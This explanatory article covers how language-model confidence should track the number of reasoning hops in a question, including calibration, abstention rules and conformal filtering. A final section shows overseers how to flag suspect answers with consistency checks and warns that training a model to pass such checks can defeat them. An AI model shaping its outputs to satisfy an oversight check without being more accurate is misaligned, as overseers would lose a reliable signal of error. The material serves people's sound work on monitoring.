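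An uncertainty marker written partway through an answer can show which hop is in doubt. When asked where the founder of the National Women's Party was born, the model named Alice Paul without the marker, then wrote it on reaching her birthplace. Guo and colleagues built the marker's training questions in the style of TriviaQA, so the multi-hop sets partly test whether it carries over to questions with more hops. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the marker usefully separated wrong answers from right ones, appearing with about 74% of the wrong and 17% of the right. On MuSiQue, it appeared with 95% of wrong answers and 85% of right ones, so it reflected how hard the questions were for the model but did little to show which answers to trust.

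### Correcting confidence at each depth

It's often impossible to retrain a model, particularly a closed one. The remaining option is to collect questions with known answers, compare the model's confidence with its accuracy, and adjust later confidences to match. The usual method, temperature scaling, converts a confidence c to log-odds, divides by a fitted number T, and converts back:

log-odds(new confidence) = log-odds(c) / T, where log-odds(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

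With T above 1, every confidence moves towards 50%. A single T can't correct a model whose confidence stays flat as questions need more hops. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98.5% confident throughout Sánchez's audit of financial questions, while its accuracy fell from 100% at two hops to 67% at five. The best single correction would lower 98.5% to 83%, the model's overall accuracy. That would be 17 points too low at two hops and 16 points too high at five.

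Fitting a separate correction at each depth solves this. In the same example, a confidence of 98.5% would become 100% at two hops, 93% at three, 76% at four and 67% at five. But each depth then needs its own labelled questions, and Sánchez's five-hop figure rests on only seven, so it could easily be wrong by 20 points. The correction also doesn't improve the ranking within each depth.

Guo and colleagues tested a milder version of the idea as a comparison. A single temperature reduced calibration error on 2WikiMultihopQA from 0.357 to 0.185. A temperature that varied with the original confidence, the length of the response and answer, and the depth of the reasoning reduced it to 0.166. The extra gain was small, and depth was only one of several inputs, so the result doesn't show how much depth contributed. More than half of the wrong answers still had confidence above 50%, compared with 3%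 after reinforcement learning.

Corrections may also fail on new kinds of questions. King and colleagues fitted temperatures on office tasks and artificial software bugs. On new office tasks, the calibration error of Qwen's directly stated confidence fell from 0.49 to 0.16. On real software bugs, it rose from 0.18 to 0.19, and the product rule's error rose from 0.09 to 0.13.

### When the depth isn't known

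Benchmarks record how many hops each question has, but for a user's question that number has to be estimated. One way is to have a model split the question into sub-questions before answering, then count them. Another is to count the facts it lists in support of its answer. Both counts will sometimes be wrong, especially for questions that seem to need fewer steps than they do, like the one about Billy Giles.

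Return to the earlier test set, half of it one-hop questions with 90% accuracy and half three-hop questions with 50%. Imagine that a classifier labels the depth correctly 80% of the time and that its mistakes are unrelated to whether the model answers correctly. Of the questions labelled one-hop, a fifth really have three hops, so only 82% of the answers are right (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%). Of those labelled three-hop, 58% are right. There are two obvious ways to set the confidence:

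| Confidence if labelled one-hop | Confidence if labelled three-hop | Average on real one-hop questions (90% right) | Average on real three-hop questions (50% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 82% | 58% |
| 82% | 58% | 77% | 63% |

The first row uses the accuracy at each real depth, without correcting for the classifier's mistakes. Its confidence is eight points too high for questions labelled one-hop and eight too low for those labelled three-hop. The second row is right for each label but 13 points off at each real depth. No pair of confidences is right both for each label and at each real depth, because matching the accuracy at each real depth would require a confidence of 103% for questions labelled one-hop.

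The second row is the better choice for someone who sees only the label, because it gives the right probability based on what they know. Corrections should therefore be fitted to *predicted* depth, using the same classifier that will run later. Calibration at the real depths is still worth checking on a benchmark, since it shows how much the classifier's mistakes worsen it.

A classifier that gives a probability for each depth does better than one that gives only a label. Suppose it gives one hop a probability of 70% and three hops 30%, and the model is right 90% of the time at one hop and 50% at three. The confidence should then be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%, or 78%. This is the law of total probability again, with the possible depths as the cases.

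### Calibrating many groups at once

Even a perfect count of hops leaves out much of what makes a question hard. On two-hop questions, GPT-4o combined facts far better when the bridge entity was a country than when it was a year.

Splitting the data by every feature soon leaves too few questions in each group. Four depths, five types of bridge entity, ten topics, and answers with or without written reasoning make 400 combinations, so MuSiQue's 2,417 validation questions would average about six in each.

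Multicalibration, an idea from research on algorithmic fairness, asks for something easier. Confidence has to match accuracy within each group separately, and the groups may overlap. In this example there are 21 groups (4 + 5 + 10 + 2), and each question belongs to four of them. A simple procedure achieves this on the calibration data:

1. Within every group, compare average confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence.
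2. Find a case where they differ by more than a chosen tolerance, such as five points.
3. Shift those confidences by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such case remains.

A shift for one group can disturb another, but the shifts must eventually stop because each one lowers the average Brier score, which can't go below zero. The score falls by the share of questions affected times the square of the gap. For example, correcting a 20-point gap on a tenth of the questions lowers it by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004.

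If depth is one of the features, this procedure directly targets calibration at each depth. But it covers only the groups on the list, not their intersections. A model's confidence could be right on average for four-hop questions but too high when a bridge is a year and too low when all the bridges are countries. Repeated adjustment can also fit chance patterns in the calibration data, so a fair test needs new questions.

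Calibration doesn't ensure accurate confidence for numbers of steps missing from the calibration data. Extrapolating from questions with fewer steps by assuming that each extra step fails independently is risky, because it would have made confidence too low for the models that Liu, Liu and colleagues tested and too high for those that Detkov and colleagues tested.

Testing the model on a modest number of labelled questions at the new depth would be far safer. With 100 different five-hop questions and accuracy of about 67%, the standard error is roughly five percentage points, small enough to detect overconfidence of 30 points.

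## When should a model decline a question that combines several facts?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points, and declining earns 0. If c is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) × L

This is above zero only when c is greater than L / (1 + L), where L is the number of right answers it takes to make up for one wrong one. The model should therefore answer above that threshold and decline below it. The threshold is 50% if L is 1, 75% if L is 3, and 90% if L is 9. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive the rule in this form in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*

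The earlier model has both facts right 90% of the time but gets only 54% of its two-hop answers right. With L = 3, answering scores an average of 0.54 − 0.46 × 3 = −0.84, so the model should decline. If its confidence is 90%, however, it calculates an expected score of 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = +0.60 and answers.

The threshold limits how many hops a question can have before a model should decline it. A model that gets each hop right 95% of the time and always combines them correctly can answer questions of up to five hops at a 75% threshold, but only up to two hops at 90%.

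Some papers scale the points differently but keep the same decision rule. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns one minus the threshold and a wrong one loses the threshold, so at a threshold of 85% a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The paper notes that such a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but no information about its true chance of being right.

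### What good abstention requires

A model needs accurate confidence at each depth, at least near the threshold, to decline the right questions (researchers call declining "abstention"). If the threshold is 75%, a model that states 80% when the true figure is 70% will answer questions it should decline. Stating 99% when the true figure is 85% does no harm, because the model should answer either way. A model can also be calibrated on average and still decline the wrong questions. In the earlier test set of one-hop questions (90% right) and three-hop questions (50% right), a model that gives 70% confidence to everything is calibrated on average, but at a 75% threshold it declines every question, including the one-hop questions that would have earned an average of 0.60 points each.

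The model also has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones among questions with the same number of hops. If it gives 54% confidence to every two-hop answer, it declines them all and earns nothing. Suppose instead that it can sort the questions into two halves, one that it gets right 90% of the time and one that it gets right 18% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 54%, but it earns 0.30 points per question by answering only the first half.

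Accurate confidence doesn't help a model decline when it should if its decision to answer doesn't depend on that confidence, or if graders penalize declining. Many benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, so L is zero and guessing is always at least as good as declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that such grading rewards unwarranted guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares it to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess might be right but a blank always scores zero. The incentive to guess matters most on deep questions, where models are least often right.

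### Why not just decline deep questions?

A fixed rule, such as declining every question with more than two hops, is simple, but it declines some questions the model would get right and answers some it would get wrong. When GPT-4o immediately answers two-hop SOCRATES questions whose facts it knew, it is right 84.5% of the time if the bridge entity is a country but only 5.7% if it is a year. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3 (L = 3), answering gains an average of 0.38 points per question for countries and loses 2.77 for years. If GPT-4o writes out its reasoning first, it should answer nearly all the SOCRATES questions whose facts it knew.

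Question length is a rough substitute for depth when depth is unknown, and it is just as unreliable. Bacellar (2026), in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, predicted whether a search had found every passage a question needed. The prediction used the question's word count and the similarity scores of the passages found. The measure below is the success rate among the questions kept, averaged over all possible levels of strictness:

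| Questions and search system | Random order | Word count alone | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA, search with a language-model judge | 0.841 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, plain search | 0.402 | 0.526 | 0.649 |
| HoVer (multi-hop claims to verify), plain search | 0.661 | 0.742 | 0.873 |

Declining the longest questions first was as good as the full method in the first row but much worse in the other two rows. Even for the same set of questions, the best rule depended on the search system.

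### Does confidence drive the decision?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to decline. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 single-fact questions with four options each and recorded its logit confidence. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline.

GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, mostly those on which its confidence had been low. Confidence predicted its decisions far better than the difficulty or wording of the question. At about 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or decline, which would be the right threshold for an L of about 3.3. GPT-4o had been told in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", so a different prompt would probably give a different threshold.

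The decisions were also not very good. When GPT-4o had to answer everything, it got 63.7% right and averaged −0.45 points per question with L = 3. When it could decline, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and averaged −0.10. That is a large improvement, but declining every question would have earned zero.

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues calculated the average difference between the internal states of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. They then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new questions. It declined 28% of questions without this change, 7% when they pushed it towards high confidence, and 66.5% when they pushed it towards low confidence. This is good evidence that the internal signal affects declining, but the signal may not be purely confidence. The researchers had sorted the questions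 by the model's confidence in its best answer minus the probability it gave to declining, so the signal may also push the model directly towards or away from declining.

Models are less reliable at adjusting for how serious a mistake would be. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o how confident it needed to be to answer, it declined more often as the requirement rose, but it was too cautious. When the required confidence was 46%, it was as likely to decline as to answer questions on which it was 80% confident.

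Wang and colleagues found the opposite fault. They told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that a wrong answer would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the models answered nearly every question even when the penalty was high. The researchers then applied the L / (1 + L) rule to each model's stated confidence to decide which questions it should answer. With penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores stayed below zero, because the models were often confident enough in wrong answers to pass the threshold.

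The wording of the prompt can affect how often a model declines much more than the threshold does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. So a model that declines often isn't necessarily doing so based on its chance of being right.

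These results are compatible if confidence influences which questions a model declines and the prompt largely determines how many. It is then safer for the model to give an answer and a confidence, and for a separate program to apply the threshold. Moon tried this with P(True), after correcting it on labelled questions. At a 50% threshold, the program accepted 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were correct. The models themselves had answered only 7% of the questions. But when Moon applied a correction fitted on TriviaQA to PopQA, which includes many obscure entities, it did worse at a 75% threshold than declining everything. A correction fitted on shallow questions could fail on deep ones in the same way.

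None of these three studies varied the number of hops, so they don't show whether models decline more as questions get deeper.

### Declining when a link is missing

Sometimes a model should decline because it has no evidence for one of the facts the question combines. *NEOQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with news articles that GPT-4o wrote about invented events, which models can't know from memory. One question is what the author of a piece linked to the hashtag #SourcingScandal questioned about a certification programme. One article names the author, Selvia Renek, and another reports that Renek doubted the programme was robust enough. The model chooses from seven options, one of which is that the question can't be answered. The researchers removed the articles containing one or both of the facts and left the rest, up to about 120 articles.

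| Model | Right with all the evidence | Declined when evidence was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning in writing | 83% | 37% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (smaller sample) | 88% | 25% |
| Phi3 mini | 80% | 3% |
| Phi3 mini, reasoning in writing | 54% | 43% |

Models that were good at answering the questions were not necessarily good at declining them. Writing out its reasoning made Phi3 mini decline far more often, but it also gave far fewer right answers. The larger Qwen model declined slightly less often when it wrote out its reasoning.

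Models were worst at declining when only the bridge was missing. In 70–91% of these failures, they chose the option that would have been right with all the evidence. In the example, a model would be given Renek's doubts about the programme and answer as if Renek wrote the piece. When the answer itself was missing, models chose a misleading option in 53–78% of the failures.

Whether the model should have declined therefore depends on what counts as success. If only correctness matters and L is 3, answering without the bridge earns points for any model that is right more than 75% of the time when it answers, but answering without the second fact loses points for every model. Glockner and colleagues count both kinds of answer as failures because they require evidence for every hop. The multiple-choice format also makes guessing easier. GPT-4 Turbo, given no articles, picked the right answer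 from four options on 53.6% of a sample of multi-hop questions, about twice the chance rate.

MuSiQue also has unanswerable versions. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) uses a set whose creators replaced one or more of the needed paragraphs with the most similar wrong ones. This is a harder test than deleting the paragraphs, because the replacements look relevant.

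Retrieved passages often lack a fact that the question requires, especially late in a chain. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) checked the passages that a search system retrieved for MuSiQue questions and found that they contained the needed fact for 68.5% of first hops but only 18.5% of fourth hops. A system that required evidence for every hop would therefore have to decline at least 81.5% of the four-hop questions.

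Training models to reason may make them worse at declining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of many kinds. Two reasoning models, one of them a version of DeepSeek-R1, declined 24% less on average than similar models without reasoning training. They often made up the missing context, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models show signs of recognising an unanswerable question but answer it anyway.

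More recent work trains models directly on when to decline. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) trains a model on the same question with growing amounts of evidence, so that it learns to decline when it has one of two facts, answer when it has both, and keep its answer when more text is added. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with reinforcement learning to decline on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The models in the *NEOQA* and *AbstentionBench* results above date from 2025 or earlier, and current frontier models may decline more reliably.

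### The price in coverage

A model that declines more questions has lower coverage, meaning that it answers a smaller share of them. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, measured this trade-off on 1,852 HotpotQA and 605 MuSiQue questions. Three models gave an answer and a confidence before seeing any documents and again after each of three batches. Chhikara stored all the replies, then replayed them under a fixed rule:

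1. If confidence is at least 70%, give the current answer.
2. Otherwise, fetch another batch of documents.
3. If confidence is still below 70% after three batches, don't answer. (The rule passes questions above 30% to someone else, but nobody answers them in the experiment.)

Chhikara ran the rule once with the models' stated confidence and once with a corrected version, fitted on separate questions. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference comes from the correction. The last column scores the results with L = 7/3, the penalty for which 70% is the right threshold. Each cell shows the result with stated confidence, then with corrected confidence:

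| Questions and model | Accuracy of given answers | Coverage | Right, out of all questions | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Mistral Small 4 | 42% → 83% | 100% → 56% | 42% → 46% | −0.93 → +0.24 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-OSS-120B | 71% → 89% | 100% → 89% | 71% → 79% | +0.03 → +0.56 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 61% → 80% | 100% → 95% | 61% → 76% | −0.30 → +0.31 |
| MuSiQue, Mistral Small 4 | 16% → 46% | 100% → 7% | 16% → 3% | −1.80 → −0.06 |
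| MuSiQue, GPT-OSS-120B | 50% → 80% | 91% → 36% | 46% → 29% | −0.61 → +0.12 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-235B | 44% → 60% | 95% → 65% | 42% → 39% | −0.84 → −0.23 |

The correction raised the accuracy of the answers the models gave by 16 to 41 points. The share of all questions answered correctly rose by up to 15 points on HotpotQA, because the models fetched more documents before answering. It fell by up to 17 points on MuSiQue, because they declined so often. By that measure the correction hurt on MuSiQue, but it helped in all six cases when the scoring included a penalty for wrong answers that matched the threshold.

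Declining wasn't always the best response to low confidence, however. If the models had fetched all three batches and always answered, they would have earned 0.43 to 0.64 points per question on HotpotQA, more than with the corrected rule. On MuSiQue they would have lost 0.28 to 0.50 points per question, worse than with the corrected rule for every model. This comparison ignores the cost of searching, and Chhikara's batches were built to contain the needed passages, which a real search might miss.

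Chhikara fitted a single correction for both sets of questions, and it also failed on the deeper set. With a 70% threshold, at least 70% of the answers the models gave should have been correct. This held on HotpotQA, but on MuSiQue, the deeper set, Mistral's accuracy was 46% and Qwen's was 60%. The correction was also fitted on answers given without documents, and by the third batch it had made calibration worse for all three models. Separate corrections for each depth and each amount of evidence might have avoided both problems.

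### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a cut-off that comes with a statistical guarantee. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applies one to systems that search up to three times. The method splits an answer into claims and scores each claim by how well it matches a retrieved document that is also relevant to the question. For each of 30 labelled questions, it finds the lowest cut-off that removes every unsupported claim. It then picks a cut-off high enough for nearly all of those questions and deletes any claim that scores below it from new answers.

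With a target of 95%, an answer to a new question is guaranteed to have at least a 95% chance of containing no unsupported claims. This guarantee assumes that the new questions are like the labelled ones (strictly, that all the questions are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely). It also assumes that the labels are correct, although here they came from a language model.

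Filtering raised the share of answers containing only supported claims from 56–76%, depending on the model and question set, to 96–97%, which met the method's 95% target. But empty answers count as successes because they contain no unsupported claims, and only 10–51% of answers had any claims left after filtering. The 95% figure therefore doesn't describe the reliability of the answers a user sees. For GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, 11% of answers had any claims left, and only 78% of those were fully supported.

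Part of the loss probably comes from having so few labelled questions. With 30, the standard formula for a 95% target picks the highest of the 30 cut-offs, so one odd question can make the system delete most claims.

The guarantee also holds only on average, not at each depth. If 80% of questions have two hops and 20% have four, a system could meet a 95% target with 99% reliability on the two-hop questions and 79% on the four-hop ones. A separate cut-off for each depth would fix this, but a 95% target would then require at least 19 labelled questions at every depth, and many more to avoid deleting most of the answers.

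Bacellar tested a related method for limiting how often the search had missed a needed passage. Its guarantee covers only the questions a system doesn't decline, so it can't succeed by returning nothing. A simpler method, which chose the threshold that just met the limit on about 500 labelled MuSiQue questions, exceeded the limit on new questions in 56–67% of trials, compared with 4–7% for the guaranteed method. With a limit of 30% failures, the guaranteed method kept 64% of questions and the simpler one kept 80%. With a limit of 20%, the guaranteed method found no acceptable threshold in 60% of trials and declined every question in those trials.

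### Partial answers

A model that can't answer a whole question may still be able to answer part of it. Suppose someone asks where the director of a film was born. The model is 95% sure who the director is and, if that's right, 40% sure of the birthplace. Its confidence in the full answer is 38%, far below a 75% threshold for answering. But it can name the director and say that it doesn't know the birthplace, so the user only has to look up the birthplace.

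A model can use the same rule to decide how much to say. It applies the threshold to each intermediate answer, using the probability that every hop so far is right, and stops before that probability falls below the threshold. Suppose the director's name scores 0.3 points when right and loses 0.9 when wrong. Giving only the name then scores 0.95 × 0.3 − 0.05 × 0.9 = +0.24 on average, while refusing scores zero and guessing the birthplace scores an average of 0.38 − 0.62 × 3 = −1.48.

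A partial answer is more dangerous if the bridge entity is wrong, because the user may look up the wrong person's birthplace and trust the result. The penalty for a wrong bridge should reflect that risk. But naming the director gives the user something to check, unlike a refusal or a birthplace alone.

If the missing fact is the bridge, the useful partial answer comes from the last fact in the chain. In the *NEOQA* example, a model could report that Renek doubted the programme was robust enough, but that no article identifies Renek as the piece's author. This gives the reader the likely answer and the reason to doubt it.

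Conformal filtering also produces partial answers by deleting some claims and keeping others, but it scores each claim separately. It could delete "Domenico Trezzini designed the fortress" and keep "Trezzini was born in Astano", which on its own answers no part of the user's question. A filter for multi-hop answers would need to delete or flag every claim that depends on a deleted one.

To give a good partial answer, a model has to identify what it's missing. *IterCOMP* (2026), a method for shortening the evidence given to a model, relies on this ability and tests it on 400 MuSiQue questions at each depth from two to four hops. Graders would also have to give credit for partial answers. A benchmark that checks only the final answer scores "I know the director but not the birthplace" as zero, the same as a refusal and lower than a lucky guess.

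## How can overseers use the relation between confidence and depth?

Overseers usually can't check enough answers to measure a model's calibration at each depth, but they can test whether its confidence in a combined question fits its confidence in the separate hops. If the two fit poorly, at least one of the confidence values is wrong, and the answer is worth checking.

### A check that needs no answer key

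For a two-hop question, the check has five steps:

1. Ask the whole question and record the model's answer and stated confidence.
2. Split the question into hops.
3. Ask the first hop in a new conversation and have the model give a probability for each likely answer.
4. Fill each of those answers into the second hop and ask, in another new conversation, how likely the model's original final answer is.
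5. Multiply the probabilities along each route, add up the routes, and compare the total with the stated confidence. Flag the answer if they differ by more than, say, 20 points.

Using separate conversations stops the model from fitting its later numbers to its earlier ones.

Suppose a model is asked where the designer of the Peter and Paul Fortress was born, and says St Petersburg with 90% confidence. In separate conversations, it gives 85% to Domenico Trezzini as the designer, but only 5% to St Petersburg as Trezzini's birthplace. Even if every other possible designer was born in St Petersburg, the probability of that answer would be only 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15, or about 19%. The overseer flags the answer because the model's stated confidence is about 71 points higher than this maximum. A single lookup of Trezzini's birthplace, Astano, then shows that the answer is wrong.

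Suppose a model is asked which currency is used where Billy Giles died, and it answers pound sterling with 85% confidence. It gives a total probability of 80% to three UK cities and 20% to Dublin, and it is 99% sure of the currency in each city. The routes to pound sterling add up to about 79%, only six points below the stated confidence, so the answer passes the check. Counting only the route through Belfast, at 40%, would have raised a false alarm.

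The total can still be too high for an immediate answer, because the model may fail to combine the facts. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that models answered both sub-questions correctly but missed the two-hop question up to 18% of the time. With a compositionality gap of that size, the 79% should fall to about 65%.

*Latent Coherence* applied nearly the same check to seven frontier models but put the evidence for each question in the prompt. The direct and computed probabilities differed on average by 1.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, so a 20-point gap would be unusual for either. Gaps were largest on multi-hop claims whose evidence used words like "usually" instead of numbers. For probabilities near 50%, the average gap on these claims was equivalent to about 15 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 19 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

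Large gaps were a sign of inaccurate answers in all seven models. When the gap was above roughly 12 points, the direct answer was two to five times as far from the truth as when the gap was below about 2.5 points. This is partly arithmetic, since two numbers far apart can't both be close to the truth.

Gemini's stated confidence was usually worse than the computed probability, but for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro the computed probability was worse. An overseer therefore shouldn't automatically replace a model's stated confidence with the computed one.

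Some gaps are also noise from the wording. Gemini and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly appeared and disappeared as the researcher reworded the questions, while much of Gemini's persisted. Overseers can tell the difference with little effort by asking a flagged question again in two or three wordings.

### Comparing answers instead of numbers

A model that is nearly certain of everything, like the Qwen model that Matta and colleagues tested, passes the check automatically. For such a model, an overseer can ignore its stated confidence and check whether it reaches the same answer when the question is asked whole and when it is split into parts.

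*Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) compares a model's direct answer to a question with the answer it reaches in steps. For example, the model answers "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" directly, then in two steps, with its own answer to the first step filled into the second, which takes three calls in total. The paper tested 12 models without built-in reasoning on four sets of questions. Models whose two answers agreed more often were more accurate, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 across the models. Agreement among ten sampled chains of thought predicted accuracy about as well on two of the sets, but its correlation was only about 0.45 on the other two, MuSiQue and StrategyQA.

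An overseer needs to pick out bad answers from a single model, which is harder than ranking models. Combining the comparison with agreement among three samples raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.16 over agreement alone. The paper calls this an "equal-cost" comparison, but the combined score needs six calls instead of three. The improvement over agreement among ten samples, a stronger baseline, was smaller but still clear on all four sets.

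Comparing a model's direct answer with the answer it gives when the question is split into parts seems to remain useful as models improve. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues report in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* that splitting questions raises accuracy less for frontier models than for other models, but that disagreement between the two answers is still a strong sign of error.

Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right. A model with a firm but false belief about the bridge entity will probably give the same wrong answer both ways, so overseers need outside evidence to catch this error.

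The split can also be wrong. If someone splits the Giles question into where he *lived* and what currency that place uses, a mismatch is not evidence about the model's answer. *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (2020) notes that low confidence in a sub-answer may mean that the sub-question is badly formed. For the 12 models, Bottman and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using splits written by people. In *Latent Coherence*, Gemini split the multi-hop claims and then audited the splits, and Claude verified them. An overseer who automates the splitting should at least have a second model confirm that the sub-questions together match the original question.

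### What earlier checks caught

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this kind of test for models whose answers people can't judge. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, overseers can tell before the tournament that at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

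Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the idea to ten rules of probability. They measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee, and counted it as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving an event and its opposite a total of 110%. One of the ten rules is the product rule for two events, the same rule that applies to a two-hop question. Together, the two studies caught failures in very different systems:

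| System | Rule | How often it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine | Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns shouldn't change its evaluation | 0.6% of positions changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| GPT-3.5, bail decisions | A worse criminal record shouldn't win bail | 5% of suspects |
| GPT-4, forecasts | Bayes' rule | 59% of question sets |
| o1-mini, forecasts | Product rule | 41% of sets from prediction markets, 66% of sets from news |

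The product rule was also one of the rules, out of ten, most closely related to accuracy. Forecasters that broke it more had worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. Several other rules had almost no relation to accuracy on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few forecasters, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations don't show that consistency causes accuracy.

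Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, brought the idea closer to multi-hop questions by testing whether a model's final answer stays the same when its own answers replace the intermediate steps. With versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4, the final answer often changed.

Systems that give each part of a problem to a different model need the check too. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) found that the combined probabilities broke the rules of probability in 33–94% of the groups of related claims tested. This can happen even when every component is coherent by itself. Retrieving documents, explaining the division of labour in the prompt, and having another language model merge the results either didn't help or made things worse. A fixed calculation outside the models made the probabilities consistent, but not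 necessarily accurate.

Training models to pass these checks could make the checks much less useful, since a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. A model that forecasts 50% for everything passes several of Paleka and colleagues' tests. They also built a forecaster that adjusted its predictions to satisfy particular rules. It became more consistent on those rules, but its consistency on other rules and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. Fluri and colleagues saw something similar when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite. Its strong violations of the rule that the two probabilities must add up to 100% fell from 11% to 3%, but its answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent.

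An overseer can reduce this risk by keeping some rules and question splits out of training and by regularly comparing flags with real errors on a small set of labelled questions. If flagged answers are no longer wrong more often than unflagged ones, the check has stopped working.

### Where to spend limited review

Splitting a question also shows which hops need attention. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (September 2026), GPT-4.1-mini answered MuSiQue questions by searching for documents at each hop. The researchers trained a small classifier to flag hops whose documents probably lacked the needed fact. Once trained, the classifier works without an answer key because it takes only the sub-question and the documents as input.

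| Flagged hops | Accuracy | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 556 |
| One | 52.9% | 868 |
| Two | 44.9% | 690 |
| Three | 38.8% | 255 |
| Four | 8.5% | 47 |

Fresh retrieval raised accuracy by 17.0 points on questions with four flagged hops, but by only 0.4 points on questions with none. The larger gain represents only eight more correct answers. Flags mark missing evidence rather than depth, but only four-hop questions can have four flags. Some of the fall in accuracy therefore probably comes from depth.

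Searching again only at flagged hops raised overall accuracy from 51.9% to 55.6%. Searching again at every hop took twice as many extra searches and reached 54.6%, but it lowered accuracy on three-hop questions by 2.1 points, probably because the extra documents were distracting. New searches made almost no difference when the first search had already found the right page but the page didn't state the fact. In those cases, a person with other sources would be more useful than another search.

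Overseers can also send questions to a stronger model when the first model is unsure of its answer. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this by forwarding the half of the questions on which small models were least confident. On reading comprehension and topic classification, this beat forwarding a random half by 1.4 to 5.6 points. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, confidence was close to useless for finding the errors that the stronger model would correct, because the small models were often confidently wrong. A perfect choice of questions on that test would have given an accuracy of 33–36% instead of 20–25%.

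Multi-hop questions answered from memory are probably more like the knowledge test, so routing them by stated confidence may work poorly. Routing by depth, or by the gap between the direct and computed confidence, could work better, but Hossen and colleagues tested neither. Their "large" models also had only 3 to 4 billion parameters.

Depth can help a human reviewer decide which answers to check. For example, if the reviewer can check 200 of 1,000 answers and the model states 95% confidence on every one, the reviewer can't use confidence to choose among them.

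| Hops | Answers | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Flagged by the check | Wrong among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 95% | 25 | – | – |
| 2 | 300 | 80% | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| 3 | 150 | 60% | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 40% | 30 | 30 | 24 |

Checking 200 answers chosen at random finds about 35 of the 175 errors. Checking all the three-hop and four-hop answers finds 90. The stated confidences are all the same, so the flags here come from comparing direct and split answers. Checking the 180 flagged answers, then the 20 unflagged four-hop ones, finds 120 errors.

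It would be wiser to use the last 20 reviews on a random sample of the unflagged answers. This finds only one or two errors instead of six, but it is the only way to learn which errors the check misses, including those on one-hop questions, which have nothing to split. Twenty answers are too few for a good estimate, but ten batches would give 200.

Deep answers take longer to verify, which reduces the advantage of checking them first. If each hop takes one lookup and the reviewer has time for 200, they can check all 50 four-hop answers and find 30 errors. Answers chosen at random need 1.75 lookups each on average, so in the same time the reviewer can check about 114 of them and find 20 errors. Intermediate answers from the split can save time, because the reviewer can check the least certain hop first and stop after finding a mistake that changes the final answer.

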